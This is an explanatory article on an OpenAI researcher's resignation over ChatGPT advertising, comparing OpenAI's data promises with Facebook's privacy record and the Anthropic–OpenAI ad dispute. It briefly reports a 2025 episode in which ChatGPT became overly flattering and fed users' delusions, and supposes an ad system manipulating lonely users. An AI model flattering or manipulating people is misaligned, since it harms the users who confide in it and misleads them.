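In Europe, the law limits how OpenAI can use old chats to choose ads. Users in the United States depend much more on the company's promises. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned because she didn't trust it to keep those promises.

Hitzig is an economist who works on privacy and transparency in markets and algorithms. She received her doctorate from Harvard in 2023 and is a fellow of the Harvard Society of Fellows, according to the Harvard Kennedy School. In two years at OpenAI, she helped shape how the company built and priced its models and contributed to its early safety policies. She left on 9 February 2026, the day the ads started, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reported. That week *The New York Times* published her essay, "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook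 Made. I Quit."

### What she argued

Hitzig doesn't think ads are wrong in themselves. "I don't believe ads are immoral or unethical," she wrote, as quoted by Tangermann, in *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust*. She accepted that AI is expensive to run and that ads can help pay for it. Her objection is to OpenAI's strategy, and it goes like this:

1. People confided in ChatGPT partly because they believed it had no agenda. OpenAI now holds what they wrote about their health, relationships and faith.
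2. Ads don't make that archive unsafe at once. Hitzig expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's rules.
3. Ad revenue puts pressure on OpenAI to use the archive more. In Hitzig's view, the ad business gives the company "strong incentives to override its own rules".
4. A company's own promises don't withstand that kind of pressure, as Facebook's history suggests.

The harm she fears is manipulation that nobody yet knows how to detect. Suppose someone often tells ChatGPT how lonely Sunday evenings are. An ad system that learns from sales might find that dating ads work well on this person on Sundays, without anyone at OpenAI having decided to exploit loneliness. (The example is invented.)

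The potential ad revenue is tempting. In January, Fortune (2026) cited a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI expected "low billions" of dollars from ads in 2026. The run rates reported since then suggest a total of about $1 billion or less. Missing the target would add to the pressure to earn more from ads.

Hitzig also thinks the pressure to increase engagement predates the ads. OpenAI says it doesn't optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, but she pointed to reports that it already optimizes for daily active users, possibly by making the chatbot more flattering, according to The Star's *A former OpenAI researcher just issued a warning about ChatGPT ads* (2026). Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented ‘Archive of Human Candor’ Is Dangerous* connected this to an episode in 2025, when ChatGPT became overly flattering and at times fed users' delusions. The episode supports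 her view that commercial goals can affect how ChatGPT behaves, but ads can't have caused it because ChatGPT had none at the time. A chatbot funded by subscriptions also earns more when people keep coming back.

### What happened to Facebook's promises

Hitzig's comparison starts with two early promises, that Facebook's users would control their data and that they could vote on changes to its policies.

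Facebook (2009) announced the votes in February of that year. The results would bind the company if more than 30 per cent of active users voted, but product decisions were exempt. In November 2012, Facebook proposed abolishing them (DW, *Facebook to end user vote*, 2012). The same package of changes let Facebook combine its data with Instagram's for advertising (*Facebook vote ends experiment with democracy*, 2012).

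Schrage (2012), writing for Facebook in *Our Site Governance Vote*, reported that 668,872 users took part in the last vote and 589,141 of them (88 per cent) wanted to keep the old policies. Facebook adopted the new ones anyway. It had over a billion users, and the result would have been binding only if more than 300 million of them had voted.

Facebook technically kept this promise, because it had announced the 30 per cent threshold at the start, but the promise protected almost nobody. OpenAI could also keep its promises and still do something most users would vote against.

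The case on data is more serious. In 2011 the FTC filed an eight-count complaint charging Facebook with deceiving its users. It alleged, among other things, that Facebook had shared personal information with advertisers after promising not to. OpenAI now makes a very similar promise. The complaint was not a finding, and Facebook settled without admitting the allegations, but the settlement required it to undergo independent privacy audits every two years for 20 years.

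Eight years later, the FTC (2019) alleged that Facebook had violated the resulting order, and Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion. The agency also alleged that Facebook had asked for phone numbers for a security feature without disclosing that it also used them for ads. The penalty was a record, but it equaled only about five weeks of Facebook's 2018 revenue of $55.8 billion.

The FTC twice accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, but it is harder to show that advertising was the reason. Many of the allegations concern outside apps, such as games and quizzes, that could collect data about a user's friends. Those apps contributed to ad sales only indirectly, by helping to make Facebook popular. The best support for Hitzig's argument is a less famous allegation from 2019, that Facebook often decided whether to enforce its rules against an app developer based on whether it was making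 money from that developer.

OpenAI depends less on ads than Facebook did. Targeted ads brought in most of Facebook's revenue in 2018, while ads bring in about 4 to 6 per cent of OpenAI's. ChatGPT's users can also pay for a plan without ads, which Facebook's users couldn't do in 2012. But people wrote their Facebook posts for an audience of friends, and many have told ChatGPT things they wouldn't tell any friend, so the damage could be worse if OpenAI broke its promises.

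Facebook is also only one company. The Decoder adds Google, whose search ads have grown more intrusive over the years, and CIPPIC cites research that found search engines had trouble with pages written to rank well. These ad-funded products were picked as examples because they got worse. Little is written about companies that kept their promises, so it is difficult to say how often such promises fail.

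### Her three alternatives

Hitzig shares OpenAI's concern about access. She most fears a chatbot that manipulates the people who use it for free and one that benefits only those who can pay. She proposed three ways to avoid both.

OpenAI could use profits from some customers, such as businesses, to pay for everyone else. But it has no profits to use, since one forecast has it burning $45 billion this year, and it might lose business customers to a competitor with fewer free users to support. Still, replacing the ad revenue would cost only about $2 billion a year at the current rate, compared with the company's total run rate of about $50 billion. If ads grow as planned, replacing that revenue will soon cost far more.

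OpenAI could instead keep the ads and give an independent body binding power over how it uses personal data. Hitzig wanted real oversight, "not a blog post of principles". Gizmodo objected that Meta had already created an Oversight Board and then "routinely ignored and flouted it". That board mainly reviews decisions about posts, so Facebook's privacy audits are a closer precedent, but they are not encouraging either. An FTC order had required the audits for years when the agency accused Facebook of violating that order.

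The 2019 order was stricter. It required an independent privacy committee on Facebook's board, compliance officers whom Mark Zuckerberg couldn't remove, and an assessor who had to gather evidence without relying mainly on management's word. OpenAI could adopt all of these measures now, but Facebook accepted them only under pressure from a regulator. If OpenAI's incentives are as strong as Hitzig says, it is unlikely to adopt them voluntarily.

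Her third proposal was to put users' data under the control of a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to act in their interests. The Decoder reported that she had Swiss data cooperatives in mind. Gille and Vayena describe one of these, MIDATA, in *How Private Individuals Maintain Privacy and Govern Their Own Health Data Cooperative*. SiliconANGLE called the proposal "perhaps wishful thinking". ChatGPT has to process a chat to answer it, so OpenAI would still handle the text, and the trust could control only what happened to it afterwards. That would be enough to keep old chats out of advertising. Running the trust may be harder, because somebody has to choose the trustees, and the turnout in Facebook's vote suggests that few users would vote.

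A law could impose similar limits on every company, so that none lost business by accepting them. Goutbeek (2026) argues in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* that ads give AI companies the incentives that degraded social media, with risks that are harder to detect. Goutbeek wants the EU to address these risks in its planned Digital Fairness Act. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggested regular independent audits and a strict separation between the staff who optimize ads and those who train the model to serve people's interests.

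### Battelle's argument about clicks

John Battelle, who has blogged about search and technology since the early 2000s, reached a similar conclusion by another route. Battelle (2026), in *Your Conversations With AI Are Now On Sale*, wrote on 22 April, a day after OpenAI had begun to sell ads by the click. (OpenAI announced the option publicly on 5 May.)

When an advertiser pays per click, it can compare ChatGPT directly with Google, Meta or Amazon. If ChatGPT's ads do worse, Battelle argues, OpenAI "will have no choice but to modify its products" until they do better. With invented numbers, the comparison might look like this:

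| | Price per click | Clicks that lead to a sale | Cost per sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | $2 | 4% | $50 |
| ChatGPT | $3 | 3% | $100 |

To keep the advertiser from moving its money to the search engine, OpenAI could double the share of clicks that lead to a sale, perhaps by using more of what it knows about each person. It could also halve its price per click to $1.50, so "no choice" is too strong. OpenAI has cut prices before, and the cost of a thousand views fell sharply between February and April. But cheaper clicks mean less revenue, and Battelle cites OpenAI's ambition to build a $100 billion ad business in less than four years. That is about 50 times the run rate before the holiday season.

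Hitzig focuses on OpenAI's promises and thinks better rules could restrain the company. Battelle argues that the market puts pressure on OpenAI however sincere its managers are, because its customers can leave and a rule that made the ads less effective would reduce its sales every day. He calls the outcome inevitable and offers no remedy.

Events since April fit Battelle's account fairly well. OpenAI has added tools that report sales and let advertisers target their own customers. In August, MediaPost's *OpenAI's New Revenue Officer Comes From Alphabet's Wiz* (2026) reported that OpenAI would have to improve its tracking tools before more advertisers raised their budgets. But competition on performance doesn't have to hurt users. An ad that more people buy from may be more useful, and OpenAI can't tell from the click alone whether the ad helped someone or wore them down.

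### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI says that the Free and Go plans need a lot of infrastructure and that ads help to fund it. Hitzig doesn't dispute this, but they disagree about whether OpenAI can take money from ads and still keep its rules.

OpenAI responds that it values trust above revenue, and for now its finances give it good reason to. Ads bring in about $2 billion a year and everything else about $48 billion, so a scandal that cost OpenAI 5 per cent of its other income would outweigh everything it earns from ads. This argument will weaken as ad revenue grows. It also applies only to changes that people would notice. Users would quickly spot an unlabeled ad, but few would know if the ad system began to give more weight to their old chats.

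On 26 March, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and low dismissal rates. It published no data, so readers don't know what the metrics were, how many people OpenAI asked, or whether it compared users who saw ads with users who didn't. The results may well be accurate, but they cover the first six weeks of ads, when Hitzig herself expected OpenAI to behave well.

A poll from the same period raises a different problem for OpenAI's argument. In Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, 83 per cent of 409 users of AI chatbots and search tools said they would keep using free versions that had ads, and only 6 per cent said they would switch to a paid plan. The sample came from Forrester's own online panel and doesn't represent the whole population. Still, if most people would stay even though they dislike ads, OpenAI can lose some trust without losing many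 users, and the threat of losing them restrains OpenAI less than the company suggests.

### Anthropic's campaign and Altman's response

Five days before Hitzig resigned, Anthropic promised to keep its chatbot, Claude, free of ads, according to Axios' *Anthropic pledges ad-free Claude, with a Super Bowl shot at ChatGPT* (2026). Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials, with titles such as "Betrayal" and "Deception", showed ads interrupting people's private conversations with an AI. They ended with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude."

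Anthropic made its case more soberly in *Claude is a space to think*. If a user mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant without ads can look for the most likely cause, while one with ads also has to consider whether there is something to sell. Anthropic also objected to ads shown separately from the answers, because they reward a company for keeping people in the chat, even when a short conversation might be the most helpful. Like Hitzig, it thought advertising incentives tend to expand once a company has revenue targets to meet.

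Altman called the commercials funny but "clearly dishonest", and said that OpenAI would obviously never run ads like that (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash*). "We are not stupid, and we know our users would reject that," he added (Communicate Online, *Anthropic Rejects Ads in Claude, Takes Aim at ChatGPT*). He also said that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people", and that more people used ChatGPT for free in Texas than used Claude in the whole United States.

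Altman had a point about the commercials. ChatGPT's ads sit in a labeled box below the answer, and viewers couldn't have learned that from the commercials. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said the commercials weren't about OpenAI, which is hard to believe given the timing. But Altman didn't address Anthropic's objection to ads that are separate from the answers, and he didn't mention Claude's free plan in his remark about rich people.

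Both companies were defending the way they make money. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from business contracts and subscriptions and has far fewer free users than OpenAI, so it gives up less by refusing ads, and refusing them helps it stand out. OpenAI has a huge number of free users, and its argument about access also supports a new source of income. These motives don't make either argument wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to Hitzig, who resigned over the issue.

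Anthropic's pledge is also no more binding than OpenAI's principles. Anthropic says that if it needs to "revisit this approach", it will be transparent about the reasons. Forrester expects Anthropic to show ads eventually too. Anyone who accepts Hitzig's argument has reason to be wary of both companies' promises, although Anthropic is under less pressure to break its pledge.

### What would prove her right or wrong

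OpenAI has added a lot to its ads since February, but a new feature breaks a promise only if it does something OpenAI promised not to do. OpenAI never promised to keep its ads as simple as they were in the first week, so an addition does not by itself support Hitzig's argument.

Windows Central's *ChatGPT is becoming a tool for "manipulating users"* quotes a passage in which Hitzig lists "appear at the bottom of answers" among OpenAI's principles. By her list, OpenAI dropped a principle in October with the ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image. But those ads are compatible with the five principles from January, which require ads to be labeled and separate from the answers and don't mention the bottom of the page.

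OpenAI's decision in April to allow ads beside general health questions better supports Hitzig's argument. The company had said in February that it would expand as its safeguards matured, so it didn't break its word. But it did loosen a rule and open more conversations to ads, as Hitzig predicted. The change also has an innocent explanation, since the old rule blocked ads even beside harmless questions about how a medicine works.

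Clear confirmation would require OpenAI to do something it had plainly ruled out, such as letting advertisers influence answers, and evidence that it did so for the revenue. That evidence would probably have to come from inside the company, as would evidence of a secret sale of chats. A formal decision to drop one of the principles would also be strong evidence, particularly if it followed a disappointing quarter.

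It is harder to say what would prove her wrong, because she gave no date. Good behaviour by OpenAI in 2026 is weak evidence, since ads are still a small part of its income. Her prediction would look mistaken if ads made up a third of that income in 2030 and independent auditors with access to OpenAI's systems found that the company still followed its January principles. She would also have to reconsider if OpenAI accepted binding limits or turned down a profitable kind of targeting because of its rules.

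Comparing ChatGPT with chatbots that have no ads could help show whether advertising makes a chatbot more flattering and harder to stop using. If ChatGPT changed in this way and its ad-free competitors did not, that would support Hitzig's argument. If they all did, the more likely cause would be competition for users, which would exist even without ads.
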